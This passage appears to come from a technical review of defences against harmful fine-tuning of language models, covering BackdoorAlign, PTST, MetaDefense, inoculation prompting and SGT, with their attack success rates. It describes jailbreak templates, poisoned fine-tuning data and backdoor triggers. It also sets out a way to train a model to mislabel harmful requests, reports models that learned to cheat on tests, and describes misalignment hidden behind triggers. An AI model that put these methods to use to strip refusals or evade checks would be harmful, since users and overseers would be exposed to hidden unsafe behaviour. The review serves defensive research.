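| BackdoorAlign | 53.5 | 64.9 | 73.0 |
| PTST | 63.5 | 66.4 | 75.3 |

The large gap at 20 epochs had closed by 50. Plain safety training apparently just took longer to fail, and a customer willing to pay for more training could have broken all three. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues that this problem is general, and that a defence that resists harmful fine-tuning at first resists less as the attacker continues. It covers attackers who fine-tune released weights themselves, and the defences it examines include Vaccine and Booster but not BackdoorAlign or PTST.

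Jiang and Pan also varied the share of harmful examples in the data. These results are for the Llama 2 base model, fine-tuned on AGNews and tested with prefix injection.

| Defence | No harmful data | 5% harmful | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 66.1 | 85.7 | 84.0 | 81.4 | 79.4 |
| Plain safety training | 70.3 | 76.2 | 79.7 | 77.8 | 77.3 |
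| BackdoorAlign | 72.3 | 77.1 | 78.8 | 79.9 | 81.5 |
| PTST | 72.3 | 77.1 | 77.8 | 75.1 | 71.7 |

Even with no harmful examples in the data, each of the safety-trained models answered at least 70% of the harmful requests. The model with no safety training answered slightly fewer. This suggests that the safety training never produced refusals in this template, so BackdoorAlign and PTST had none to preserve. Jiang and Pan don't give the rate before fine-tuning, so training on sorting news stories may instead have been enough to remove the refusals.

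The chat version of Llama 2 seems to have been much safer before the attack. Jiang and Pan tested it with RobustKV, a defence that discards the parts of a prompt that get the least attention from the model. It answered between 0.7% and 5.2% of requests before the attack, depending on the template, and between 31.7% and 64.5% after fine-tuning on partly harmful data. Some of the low starting rate may be due to RobustKV, but in this case the fine-tuning clearly caused most of the loss of safety.

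The runs with poisoned data are outside the threat model for which Lyu and colleagues designed PTST. The run without harmful data comes closest to it, but is still partly outside because it uses a jailbreak template. Lyu and colleagues wrote that stopping jailbreaks would require better safety training, and they mostly tested requests that the original model already refused. The experiment therefore shows how PTST performs when used for more than its designers claimed.

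The test is within BackdoorAlign's threat model, because Wang and colleagues assumed a malicious customer who can send the model any query, including one in a jailbreak template.

### Why BackdoorAlign did better in its own paper

BackdoorAlign let through 36.2% of direct requests in this test, compared with 3.64% in Wang and colleagues' main experiment. Template mismatch can't explain the difference, because the model saw direct requests in safety training. The two experiments differ in many other ways.

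| | Wang and colleagues | Jiang and Pan |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-2-7B-Chat, with Meta's safety training | Llama-2-7B base, with their own safety training |
| Customer's data | 100 harmful examples | 100 harmful and 900 task examples |
| Weights trained | All | LoRA only |
| Epochs | Default settings for Llama 2 | 20 |
| Safety examples | 11, one for each category in the test | Number and source not given |
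| Test requests | 275 | Number not given |
| Judge | List of refusal phrases | Moderation classifier |

The starting model probably matters most. Jiang and Pan also tested Llama-2-7B-Chat, with AGNews as the harmless task and 10% harmful data. BackdoorAlign let through 6.8% of direct requests on the chat model, compared with 38.0% on the base model after fine-tuning on the same task. The chat model's result is close to Wang and colleagues' own results for mixed data, 10.55% with dialogue summaries and 6.91% with SQL queries. Hsiung and colleagues started from the base model, used a moderation classifier, and got 27.33%.

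This makes sense if a secret string is easier to tie to refusals in a model that already refuses reliably. Meta's safety training was far more extensive than 20 passes through 10,000 examples, so the chat model started with stronger refusals. However, Hsiung and colleagues found that their own safety training of the base model made little difference to how well BackdoorAlign withstood 100 harmful examples. Safety training may need to be as thorough as Meta's to help.

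Some of the other differences matter less. LoRA is not the cause, since Wang and colleagues got 2.91% with it. The judge can't account for much either, because Jiang and Pan presumably used the same classifier for the chat model and still got 6.8%. The number of epochs could have contributed. With batches of 10 examples, 20 epochs come to about 2,000 weight updates. Longer training weakened the defences on Qwen, but no experiment isolates this effect on Llama 2.

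The implementation is harder to assess because Jiang and Pan don't say how many safety examples they gave BackdoorAlign, where these came from or whether they were all in direct form. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the choice of examples alone could move the ASR from 3.64% to 20.73%. Jiang and Pan also don't say which safety prompt they used for PTST. Their templates for the base model have no place for a system prompt, so it is unclear where they put the secret string or the safety prompt. PTST may have been at a particular disadvantage on this model, which Meta had not trained to follow a safety prompt.

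The plain safety-training baseline is uncertain too, because Jiang and Pan don't say whether they left out the harmful answers in the safety-training data. Half of the 5,000 harmful requests have such answers, which both Jiang and Pan's method and Booster need, but ordinary training on them would teach a model to comply. Jiang and Pan also don't give the number of test requests, although Huang and colleagues, whose setup they follow, used 1,000.

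These gaps make the 36.2% figure a poor estimate of how BackdoorAlign would perform in a careful deployment. The results for unseen templates are more convincing because they also hold for the chat model, where both defences did well on direct requests. The table gives the ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on AGNews with 10% harmful data.

| Defence | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
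|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain safety training | 11.1 | 56.8 | 55.2 | 66.6 |
| BackdoorAlign | 6.8 | 59.6 | 67.3 | 58.0 |
| PTST | 9.4 | 58.9 | 57.1 | 63.8 |

In this test, BackdoorAlign's rate rose from 6.8% to about 60% or more when the attacker wrapped the requests in a template. A likely reason is that the template had itself become a trigger, like the three arbitrary words that Qi and colleagues added to harmful requests, since all 100 harmful examples paired it with a compliant answer. If the safety examples were in direct form, training never combined the secret string with the template. When the test combined them, the template's effect towards compliance usually outweighed the string's effect towards refusal.

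A provider could try wrapping its own safety examples in a range of templates, but it would have to guess which ones attackers will use. Jiang and Pan did not test this approach.

### Recognition without refusal

Jiang and Pan first suspected that the models could not tell a wrapped harmful request from a harmless one. To check, they plotted the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless requests using t-SNE, which draws a two-dimensional map where similar items usually end up close together. The harmful requests were separate from the three harmless tasks on the map, whichever template they were in.

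They then built a classifier from a second copy of the language model with one extra layer on top. They trained it on direct harmful requests and harmless Alpaca instructions, without any of the three attack templates. With Llama 2 as the second copy, it still missed less than 1% of the harmful requests in each template. It missed at most 1.1% with Qwen and up to 8.1% with Llama 3.2.

Jiang and Pan conclude from this that the models fail to act on what they recognise. Their conclusion fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that training a model to accept harmful requests barely changes its internal signal of harmfulness.

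Zhao and colleagues also showed that the signals for harmfulness and refusal have different effects. They took harmless instructions and added a question about whether the prompt could cause harm, to which the model would normally answer "No". Pushing the model's internal state in the direction associated with harmfulness changed the answer to "Certainly", while pushing it in the direction associated with refusal generally left the answer as "No". This is better evidence than a map of the signals, because it shows that changing the harmfulness signal changes the model's judgement.

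Latent Guard is a detector that uses the harmfulness signal to check whether a request's internal representation is closer to those of harmful or harmless requests. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, it was right 75% of the time with Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate moderation model.

There is also evidence against reading too much into such results. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested simple classifiers trained on the internal representations of seven chat models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The classifiers were at least 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets used in training, but much less accurate on harmful requests from other datasets. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one classifier's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 29.0% on HarmBench and 41.7% on AdvBench.

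They traced the problem to surface features. When they replaced the harmful part of a request with something innocent, such as changing "bomb" to "bread" in a question about how to make one, the classifiers still labelled most of the requests harmful. Rephrasing the innocent versions largely fixed this. The classifiers also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

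These findings weaken Jiang and Pan's evidence. The harmless requests on their map are maths problems, film reviews and news stories, which differ from the harmful requests in subject and format as well as in harmfulness, so the map might look much the same even if the model had no concept of harm. Their test also used new templates, but the harmful requests inside them came from the same source as the classifier's training data. The result is good evidence that the classifier can recognise harmful requests in new templates, but it doesn't show that it would recognise a new kind of harmful request or correctly classify harmless requests that sound dangerous.

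### Asking the model to judge the request

Jiang and Pan's own defence, MetaDefense, has the model that writes the answers also detect harmful requests. Before any customer fine-tunes the model, the provider trains it to answer "harmful" or "harmless" to two short questions, one about the user's request and one about the answer so far.

The provider makes the training examples by inserting a question and its correct one-word answer into the safety-training data. If the question is about the user's request, the correct word depends only on the request, so it is "harmful" even if the model went on to refuse. If the question is about the model's response, the provider cuts the response at a random point, and the correct word is "harmful" only if the response is harmful, so a refusal counts as harmless.

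After the customer's fine-tuning, the provider's software handles each request as follows:

1. It adds the first question after the request and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the two words. If "harmful" is more likely, it returns a fixed refusal.
2. Otherwise, the model starts its answer and writes *k* tokens.
3. The software adds the second question after the partial answer. If "harmful" is now more likely, it stops the answer and adds a safety message. If not, the model writes another *k* tokens, and the software checks again.

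The number of tokens between checks depends on how confident the model is:

$$k = \gamma \cdot p(\text{harmless})$$

Jiang and Pan suggest setting γ to 32. If the model gives "harmless" a probability of 0.95, it generates about 30 tokens before the next check, compared with about 19 at a probability of 0.6. A smaller γ catches more harmful answers but slows down harmless ones.

The table compares the average ASR of MetaDefense with that of the separate classifier from the previous experiment.

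| Model and defence | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, MetaDefense | 1.0 | 1.7 | 7.2 | 4.1 |
| Llama 2, separate classifier | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Qwen 2.5, MetaDefense | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, separate classifier | 0.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.2, MetaDefense | 0.1 | 9.1 | 1.5 | 4.3 |
| Llama 3.2, separate classifier | 0.9 | 0.1 | 8.1 | 0.2 |

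MetaDefense let through far fewer harmful requests than BackdoorAlign or PTST on every model and template, and its task accuracy was similar to or higher than that of plain safety training. In the longer fine-tuning of Qwen, its ASR was still only 2.4% after 100 epochs. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned on AGNews with 10% harmful data, it cut the ASR under prefix injection from 54.0% to 1.5% with no loss of accuracy. Before the attack, GPT-3.5 Turbo had answered 15.0% of harmful requests.

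Nearly all the benefit comes from the question about the request. On Llama 2, that question alone gave rates between 1.4% and 7.5%, depending on the template, and adding the checks on the answer lowered them by at most 1.5 percentage points. The checks on the answer alone gave rates between 10.4% and 32.8%.

The defence depends on training the model to answer the questions. When Jiang and Pan put them to a Llama 2 model without this training, between 56.9% and 71.2% of harmful requests still got through, compared with 0.2% to 6.4% with it. Without the training, the model could not reliably report whatever its internal representations contained. The training may have taught it to report a judgement it was already making, or may have taught it much of the judgement itself.

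### Errors, costs and untested attacks

On Llama 2, the question about the request missed between 0.4% and 3.0% of direct harmful requests, depending on the fine-tuning task. It missed up to 7.4% under prefix injection, up to 5.5% under refusal suppression and between 6.5% and 8.0% under role play. False alarms were rare, with no news stories or maths problems flagged and at most 1.38% of film reviews, but those are easy cases. Jiang and Pan did not try any of Wang, Wei and colleagues' harmless questions with alarming words, which would better test whether MetaDefense refuses too much.

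The extra computation is small because the software can reuse the work the model has already done on the request. The table gives the memory use and average time per request. The harmful requests used the refusal-suppression template.

| Defence | Memory (GB) | Harmful request (seconds) | GSM8K problem (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorAlign | 26.3 | 7.39 | 3.61 |
| PTST | 26.3 | 3.95 | 3.65 |
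| MetaDefense | 26.3 | 0.56 | 3.67 |
| Separate classifier | 52.6 | 0.08 | 3.52 |

MetaDefense is quick with harmful requests because it usually rejects them before the model writes anything. The separate classifier is faster still and had the lower ASR in eight of the 12 comparisons above, but it doubles memory use. This may matter less for a large service, since one classifier could screen requests for many customers' models. The customer also never trains the classifier, so harmful data can't weaken it.

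With MetaDefense, the customer fine-tunes the same model that judges whether requests and answers are harmful. Jiang and Pan tried to exploit this with harmful training examples containing false statements that the request and the answer were harmless. The ASR on Qwen stayed at 0.2% or below. This attack used direct requests, and the false statements were not answers to the provider's questions. A customer who knew the exact wording of those questions could upload harmful requests followed by the question and the word "harmless", which would train the model to give the wrong answer. Jiang and Pan don't report testing this. A provider could keep the wording secret, as with the random string in BackdoorAlign, or search uploaded data for it.

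MetaDefense also works only if the provider runs the model. Someone who downloads the weights can leave out the questions, just as they could leave out a secret string or a safety prompt.

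## Inoculation prompting: asking for the bad behaviour during training

BackdoorAlign, PTST and MetaDefense all require the provider to add text whenever someone uses the model. In inoculation prompting, the developer adds text only during training and uses it to ask for the behaviour they want to avoid. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) developed the method independently and published it in October 2025 in two papers that share the main title *Inoculation Prompting*.

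The method is for training data that teach something useful and something unwanted at the same time. A set of programming solutions might teach a model to write Python but also to cheat on tests, for example, and cleaning the data may cost too much. The developer takes four steps:

1. Write a short instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant."
2. Add it to the training prompts and leave the answers as they are.
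3. Fine-tune the model in the usual way.
4. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan and colleagues put the instruction in the system prompt. Wichers and colleagues put it in the user's message, because in early tests the model lost more of the useful skill when the instruction was in the system prompt.

The table compares the method with the two defences from 2024.

| | BackdoorAlign | PTST | Inoculation prompting |
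|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt added in training | Secret string, on the safety examples only | None | Request for the unwanted behaviour |
| What the model learns under that prompt | To refuse harmful requests | – | The useful skill and the unwanted behaviour |
| Prompt added in use | Secret string | Safety prompt | None needed |
| What can undo the protection | Leaving the string out | Leaving the safety prompt out, or a user overriding it | Using the training prompt, or something like it |

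A provider has much less control over what users type than over its own text, so the last row shows a potential weakness of inoculation prompting even on the provider's own service.

### Spanish, capital letters and insecure code

Tan and colleagues first tried the method on a harmless example. They rewrote the answers to grade-school maths problems in Spanish, all in capital letters, and fine-tuned models on them with a prompt that asked for one of the two traits. One of the models was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. After training with the Spanish prompt, it gave 75% of its answers in capitalised English when the test prompt asked it only to be helpful and concise. After training with the capitals prompt, it gave 96% in ordinary Spanish. The training data contained no examples of either combination. The 75% figure fell to 35% when the test prompt did not ask for concise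 answers.

The main experiment concerns emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues had discovered earlier. They fine-tuned a model on answers that contained insecure code and didn't warn the user about it. The model then behaved badly even in conversations unrelated to code, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice.

Tan and colleagues repeated this with GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model from 2025. They asked each fine-tuned model eight open-ended questions, 100 times each, and had another model judge the answers. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples almost eliminated misaligned answers when the test had no system prompt. "You are evil" worked much less well, and a prompt that described a model writing code but did not mention any flaws in it had no benefit.

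The method stopped the bad behaviour from spreading to other subjects, but the fine-tuned models still wrote insecure code without the prompt. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because their prompt described general malice and not insecure code.

*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a similar effect in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. A strongly worded inoculation prompt reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%.

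### Cheating on tests, and a comparison with PTST

Wichers and colleagues targeted behaviour that appears directly in the training data. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a 2024 base model, on programming problems that each came with one test case. The training answers were cheats that just returned the value the test expected. The inoculation prompts asked for code that passes the given test, and some also asked for it to fail on other inputs. The researchers then removed the prompt and checked the model's code against the visible test and two hidden ones.

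With two of the four inoculation prompts, the trained model solved more problems than the original model, even when every training answer was a cheat. It had presumably still learned Python syntax and how to follow instructions from those answers. When half the training answers were cheats, the trained model solved more problems than the original with all four prompts.

The other experiments used small models to test three different kinds of unwanted behaviour:

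- **Misleading patterns:** Llama 3 8B learned to rate restaurant reviews from data in which every review that mentioned ambiance was positive. The best prompt recovered most of the accuracy that this pattern cost.
- **Agreeing with wrong answers:** Gemma 2B learned from maths conversations in which the user was always right. Most prompts saying that the user was correct reduced its later agreement with wrong answers, but changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one of them much less effective.
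- **Abuse:** Qwen2-7B learned to argue from persuasive but toxic Reddit replies. Four of the five prompts made its replies less abusive than PTST did.

The second result may not be robust. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* (2026) used a rebuilt version of the maths test that makes shortcuts harder to learn, and found that inoculated models rarely corrected the user.

Wichers and colleagues report that inoculation prompting consistently did better than PTST. In their version of PTST, they trained the model on the flawed data with no added instruction, then tested it with an instruction against the bad behaviour, such as a request for a general solution. The comparison suggests that a prompt added after training is a weak remedy for bad behaviour in the training data, but it doesn't test PTST well, because PTST is meant for harmless data.

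### Why asking for the behaviour may prevent it

Both groups offer roughly the same explanation. If the prompt already makes the unwanted behaviour likely, fine-tuning has less to change. A prompt that raises a token's probability from 1% to 50%, for example, would lower its loss from 4.6 to 0.7 before training starts. The useful skill is still unlikely under the prompt, so the model has to learn it from training.

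Tan and colleagues tested this by first training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer in German when the system prompt was "You are Alice" and in Spanish when it was "You are Bob". They then fine-tuned it on more German answers. When this second stage used an ordinary prompt, the model began to answer in German as Bob too, but when it used "You are Alice", the model continued to answer in Spanish as Bob. Without the first stage, the Alice prompt no longer limited the spread of German. The prompt evidently worked because the model had already learned to associate Alice with German. A similar experiment with capital letters gave a weaker effect.

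Wichers and colleagues put the explanation into a simple mathematical model. Let *T*(*M*, *C*) be how strongly model *M* shows a trait in context *C*. The original model is *M*₀, and *M*ₛ is the model after training with inoculation prompt *s*. The context with the prompt is *C*ₛ, and the neutral context without it is *C*₀. They assume that training succeeds fully, so that with the prompt present the trait reaches the level *T*\* that the training data reward. They also define *k* as the change in the neutral context divided by the change in the prompted one:

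$$k = \frac{T(M_s, C_0) - T(M_0, C_0)}{T(M_s, C_s) - T(M_0, C_s)}$$

Replacing *T*(*M*ₛ, *C*ₛ) with *T*\* gives the effect of training on the model's behaviour without the prompt:

$$T(M_s, C_0) - T(M_0, C_0) = k\,\bigl(T^* - T(M_0, C_s)\bigr)$$

Suppose the data show an unwanted trait at 90 on a scale of 100, and the original model shows it at 10 without the prompt and 80 with it. If *k* is 1, training raises the trait by 10 points, from 10 to 20, whereas ordinary training would raise it to 90. A good prompt therefore makes the original model show as much of the unwanted trait as possible and as little of the wanted one. A developer can check this before training.

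In four of Wichers and colleagues' five tests, prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training also prevented more of it, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The fifth test used the Qwen2 base model, which did not follow any of the inoculation prompts before training. Two of those prompts still worked very well, which the mathematical model does not explain.

They also tested the formula on writing style, using GPT-4.1 mini. When they trained the model on playful, brief answers with a prompt that asked for brevity, it learned the playfulness but almost none of the brevity. The method failed on playful, empathetic answers with a prompt that asked for playfulness, because the prompt also drew out empathy and kept the model from learning it. Across 32 comparisons, *k* was close to 1, which means training changed the model by about the same amount with and without the prompt.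 If that held in every context, inoculation would prevent learning rather than just hide the behaviour behind the prompt.

### The behaviour comes back under similar prompts

Tan and colleagues found that the protection from inoculation does not hold in every context. They tested other system prompts on the GPT-4.1 models inoculated against insecure code. "You are malicious" and "You are evil" brought the misalignment back, though the models might simply have been obeying the prompt. But "You write insecure code" also brought some of it back, and so did "You write secure code", which describes the opposite of the training data.

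*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) found the same with prompts that have no obvious connection to code or malice. The researchers trained eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The models then gave misaligned answers under system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original GPT-4.1 nor models trained on secure code did this, so obedience to the system prompt can't explain it. The rate of misaligned answers varied by prompt and reached 31%.

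A second experiment shows how unpredictable the triggers can be. The training data combined 3,000 harmless examples with 90 that gave the assistant biographical details matching Adolf Hitler's, all 90 with the same unusual formatting. After ordinary fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 identified itself as Hitler in 31% of answers when the formatting was present. The researchers then trained ten models with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without a system prompt, this suppressed the persona in nine of them, seven of which used the name Hitler in at most 1% of answers. With the inoculation prompt back in place, the rate was nearly 100%. "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also raised it substantially. Under "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate ranged from 0% to 90% across models. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and the persona returned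 only under prompts very similar to that one.

Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for a way to predict which prompts will bring back the bad behaviour after inoculation prompting. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on five sets of bad advice with the "malicious, evil" prompt. The smaller model then gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with an empty system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the prompt used in training.

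For each test prompt, they compared the model's internal state just before it answered with its average state on the training examples. In the smaller model, this similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity in the meaning of the text. In the larger model, the figures were 0.77 and 0.51. These are correlations, so they don't prove that the internal state causes the behaviour, but a similar measure could help test whether compliance spreads between similar templates in PTST.

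An unusual word does not solve the problem. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) trained models with prompts built around an invented token. Every cue that resembled the training prompts increased misalignment, and even negated prompts and English synonyms of the token often did too.

### How much of the effect is only hiding?

If training ties the behaviour to whatever prompt is present, an irrelevant prompt should suppress it too. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, repeated seven experiments from the two 2025 papers with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In five of them, these sentences noticeably suppressed some of the traits the data taught.

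Riché and Warncke also replaced the fixed inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, which makes it harder for the model to tie its behaviour to particular words. This usually restored the wanted trait where the fixed prompt had suppressed it, but often also brought back much of the unwanted trait. They conclude that part of the benefit comes from the mismatch between training and test prompts. The size of that part varies between experiments, and each result comes from a single training run.

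There is also good evidence that the meaning of the prompt matters. Unrelated instructions did much worse than real inoculation prompts in Wichers and colleagues' coding experiment. In the experiment with 6.9-billion-parameter models, real inoculation prompts worked better than placebo prompts, and some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing. The method therefore seems both to reduce how much of the behaviour the model learns and to tie some of what it does learn to the training context.

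The second effect resembles the pattern in the PTST grid, where fine-tuning often did the most damage under the template used in training. It also works in the opposite direction from BackdoorAlign, where some of the learned refusals carried over to prompts without the secret string. A provider benefits when refusals spread beyond the prompt they were trained with, but is harmed when malicious behaviour does.

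### Other fixes that hide misalignment

Dubiński and colleagues found hidden misalignment after two more common remedies. To test the first, diluting the bad data, they fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with harmless chat. They then asked the models ordinary questions, with and without a system prompt instructing them to format their answers as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, Python prompt | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, Python prompt |
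|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Without the Python prompt, even the models trained on 90% insecure code looked safe. Models trained with Qi and colleagues' three-word trigger also looked safe in tests that left the trigger out, but here nobody intended the Python prompt to be a trigger.

The second remedy, training on harmless data afterwards, worked better. After 10,000 harmless examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.41% of the time with the Python prompt, but that was still about ten times the rate without the prompt.

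### Use at Anthropic

Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic paper by MacDiarmid and colleagues on models that learned to cheat during reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Telling the models during training that cheating was acceptable reduced the resulting emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%, and Anthropic began using the method in production training of its Claude models. The tests did not include the training prompt, so they would not have shown how much misalignment that prompt could bring back.

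Reinforcement learning may carry less of this risk than the fine-tuning experiments, because a model learns from its own answers and usually writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both features using ordinary fine-tuning on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When GPT-4.1 learned from its own answers, 11.6% of its later answers under the inoculation prompt were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when it learned from another model's. Benign and opposite versions of the prompt no longer produced misaligned answers. Learning from its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B. Including the written reasoning lowered the rate for DeepSeek-V3.1 from 6.3% to 3.1%.

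Direct tests with reinforcement learning have given mixed results. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models cheated almost every time with the training prompt and almost never without it. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that inoculation prompting prevented only some of the cheating and did so unreliably.

### Could it protect refusals?

None of these experiments fine-tuned a safety-trained model on harmful requests with compliant answers, so they don't show whether inoculation prompting would preserve refusals under that attack. Two tests of refusals after other kinds of training are not encouraging. After fine-tuning on insecure code, Tan and colleagues' inoculated models gave slightly more harmful answers on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, than models trained without the prompt, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wichers and colleagues found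 slightly fewer harmful answers in two models trained to cheat on tests, but more in a third, Qwen2.5-7B. Training a model to follow bad instructions could plausibly make it more willing to follow others.

A more basic problem is that the prompt has to produce the unwanted behaviour before training, and a safety-trained model may refuse. *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with data that taught a model to write in capitals and to produce hate speech. The model refused to produce hate speech when given the inoculation prompt, and the method then failed to suppress hate speech after training. A provider trying to preserve its model's refusals would face the same difficulty, because a prompt to answer harmful requests would work best on a model that had already stopped refusing them.

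The method would suit a fine-tuning service in one way, because a provider might not need to know what trigger a malicious customer has used or which examples contain it. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a mixture of secure and insecure code, with a trigger in the prompts for the insecure half. An inoculation prompt that described a malicious assistant activated by "an unusual token" greatly weakened the trigger, without identifying it or the examples that contained it. But the customer could later search for wording that brings the behaviour back, and the 2026 results suggest that this might not take long.

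Riché and colleagues replace the prompt with a set of LoRA weights, called an adapter. They train this adapter to show the bad behaviour, keep it fixed while a second adapter learns the task, and then discard the first. This worked on the hate speech data. In three experiments where inoculation prompts had left the model open to accidental triggers, they found no new accidental triggers with the simplest version of the adapter. However, this version retained less of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did. They did not test the method against a customer who uploads harmful requests with compliant answers.

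## Two 2026 methods that build refusal into the weights

The tests of inoculation prompting don't cover harmful fine-tuning. Two methods from July 2026 address that attack and try to make refusals hold without a secret string or a safety prompt. Each uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher and trains a second copy to imitate its refusals. *SGT* (Shin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this before release, to prepare the model for attack. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (Guo, Ma and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the one that wrote *IH-Challenge*) does it after an attack, to repair the model.

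### A trigger used only in training

The Safety Guidance Trigger (SGT) is for models with downloadable weights. A provider who releases the weights can't force anyone to use a particular system prompt, which rules out BackdoorAlign. Shin and colleagues therefore use a trigger while training the model, then release the model without the trigger.

BackdoorAlign chooses a random string in advance and trains the model to react to it. The first stage of SGT instead keeps the model fixed and searches for a trigger that makes it refuse. This trigger is "soft", meaning that it is a single list of numbers in the form the model uses internally to represent a token, and it doesn't have to match any real word.

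Let θ₀ be the frozen weights, φ the trigger, *x* a harmful request and *r* a standard refusal of *T* tokens. The search minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_1(\phi) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_{\theta_0}(r_t \mid r_{<t}, x, \phi)\right] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x,\phi)\,\big\|\,p_{\theta_0}(\cdot \mid x,\phi+\varepsilon)\big)\right]$$

The first term falls as the refusal becomes more likely. The second adds a little random noise ε to the trigger and penalises any change in the model's output, which discourages triggers that work only at one exact point. The change is measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are the same and measures how far one is from the other.

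The second stage trains the model to behave as if the trigger were always there. The frozen teacher reads each harmful request with the trigger, and the student reads the same request without it. Training then moves the student's internal state towards the teacher's at each of the model's *L* layers. If *h*ₛ is the student's state and *h*ₜ the teacher's, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left\|h_s^{\ell}(x) - h_t^{\ell}(x,\phi)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

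On its own, this loss might teach the student to refuse everything. Shin and colleagues therefore also train it to answer harmless requests correctly, and add a term that keeps those requests away from the states linked to refusal. For a harmless request *x*, let *d*(*x*) be the average squared distance between the student's state and the teacher's state with the trigger present. The extra term is

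$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{repel}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log\left(1 + \frac{1}{d(x) + \varepsilon_r}\right)\right]$$

The small constant εᵣ prevents division by zero. The penalty is large when the two states nearly coincide and fades as they move apart. The full loss for the second stage adds both terms to the ordinary training loss on harmless requests:

$$\mathcal{L}_2(\theta) = \alpha_{\text{align}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \alpha_{\text{repel}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{repel}}(\theta)$$

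SGT is applied entirely before the attacker has the model, so it isn't a fine-tuning-stage defence. Shin and colleagues group it with Vaccine and Booster.

### How long the protection lasts

Shin and colleagues applied SGT to several small base models, then fine-tuned all the weights on harmful requests with compliant answers. The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B-Base, a 2025 model, on 500 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. Each figure is the percentage of answers that the moderation classifier Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe. The table also includes RepNoise, which adds noise to the model's representations of harmful content, and SDD, which trains the model to give irrelevant answers to harmful requests.

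| Defence | Before the attack | 100 steps | 300 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.6 | 42.2 | 49.2 | 48.2 |
| Vaccine | 0.4 | 26.2 | 42.2 | 51.8 |
| RepNoise | 0.0 | 25.2 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| SDD | 13.6 | 42.4 | 46.6 | 48.0 |
| Booster | 0.2 | 1.6 | 13.2 | 43.0 |
| SGT | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 37.8 |

SGT did best throughout, but by 500 steps its lead over no defence had shrunk to about 10 points, so it delays the damage more than it prevents it. The largest attack tested was 500, though its exact size is a little uncertain because the paper uses "steps" and "examples" interchangeably. Shin and colleagues themselves say attackers usually use 1,000 to 10,000 examples.

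The 37.8% figure may be high for SGT. All the alternative settings tested gave lower rates at 500 steps, between 24.4% and 30.4%. All the experiments used one random seed, so it's hard to say how much of this difference is due to the settings.

On Llama-3.1-8B, SGT reached 24.6% after 100 steps, compared with 46.0% for Booster and 53.0% for no defence. The gap at 100 steps was larger on a small IBM model that uses only some of its weights for each token, with 10.6% for SGT and at least 48.8% for everything else. After 200 steps, SGT had risen to 35.8%.

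The results for Mistral-7B-v0.3 are hard to interpret because the two judges' scores conflict. After 100 steps, Llama Guard labelled almost the same share of answers unsafe with SGT (34.0%) as with no defence (37.6%). GPT-5.1 scored the same test from 1 (safe) to 5 (highly harmful), and its average score was 1.39 with SGT and 3.23 with no defence.

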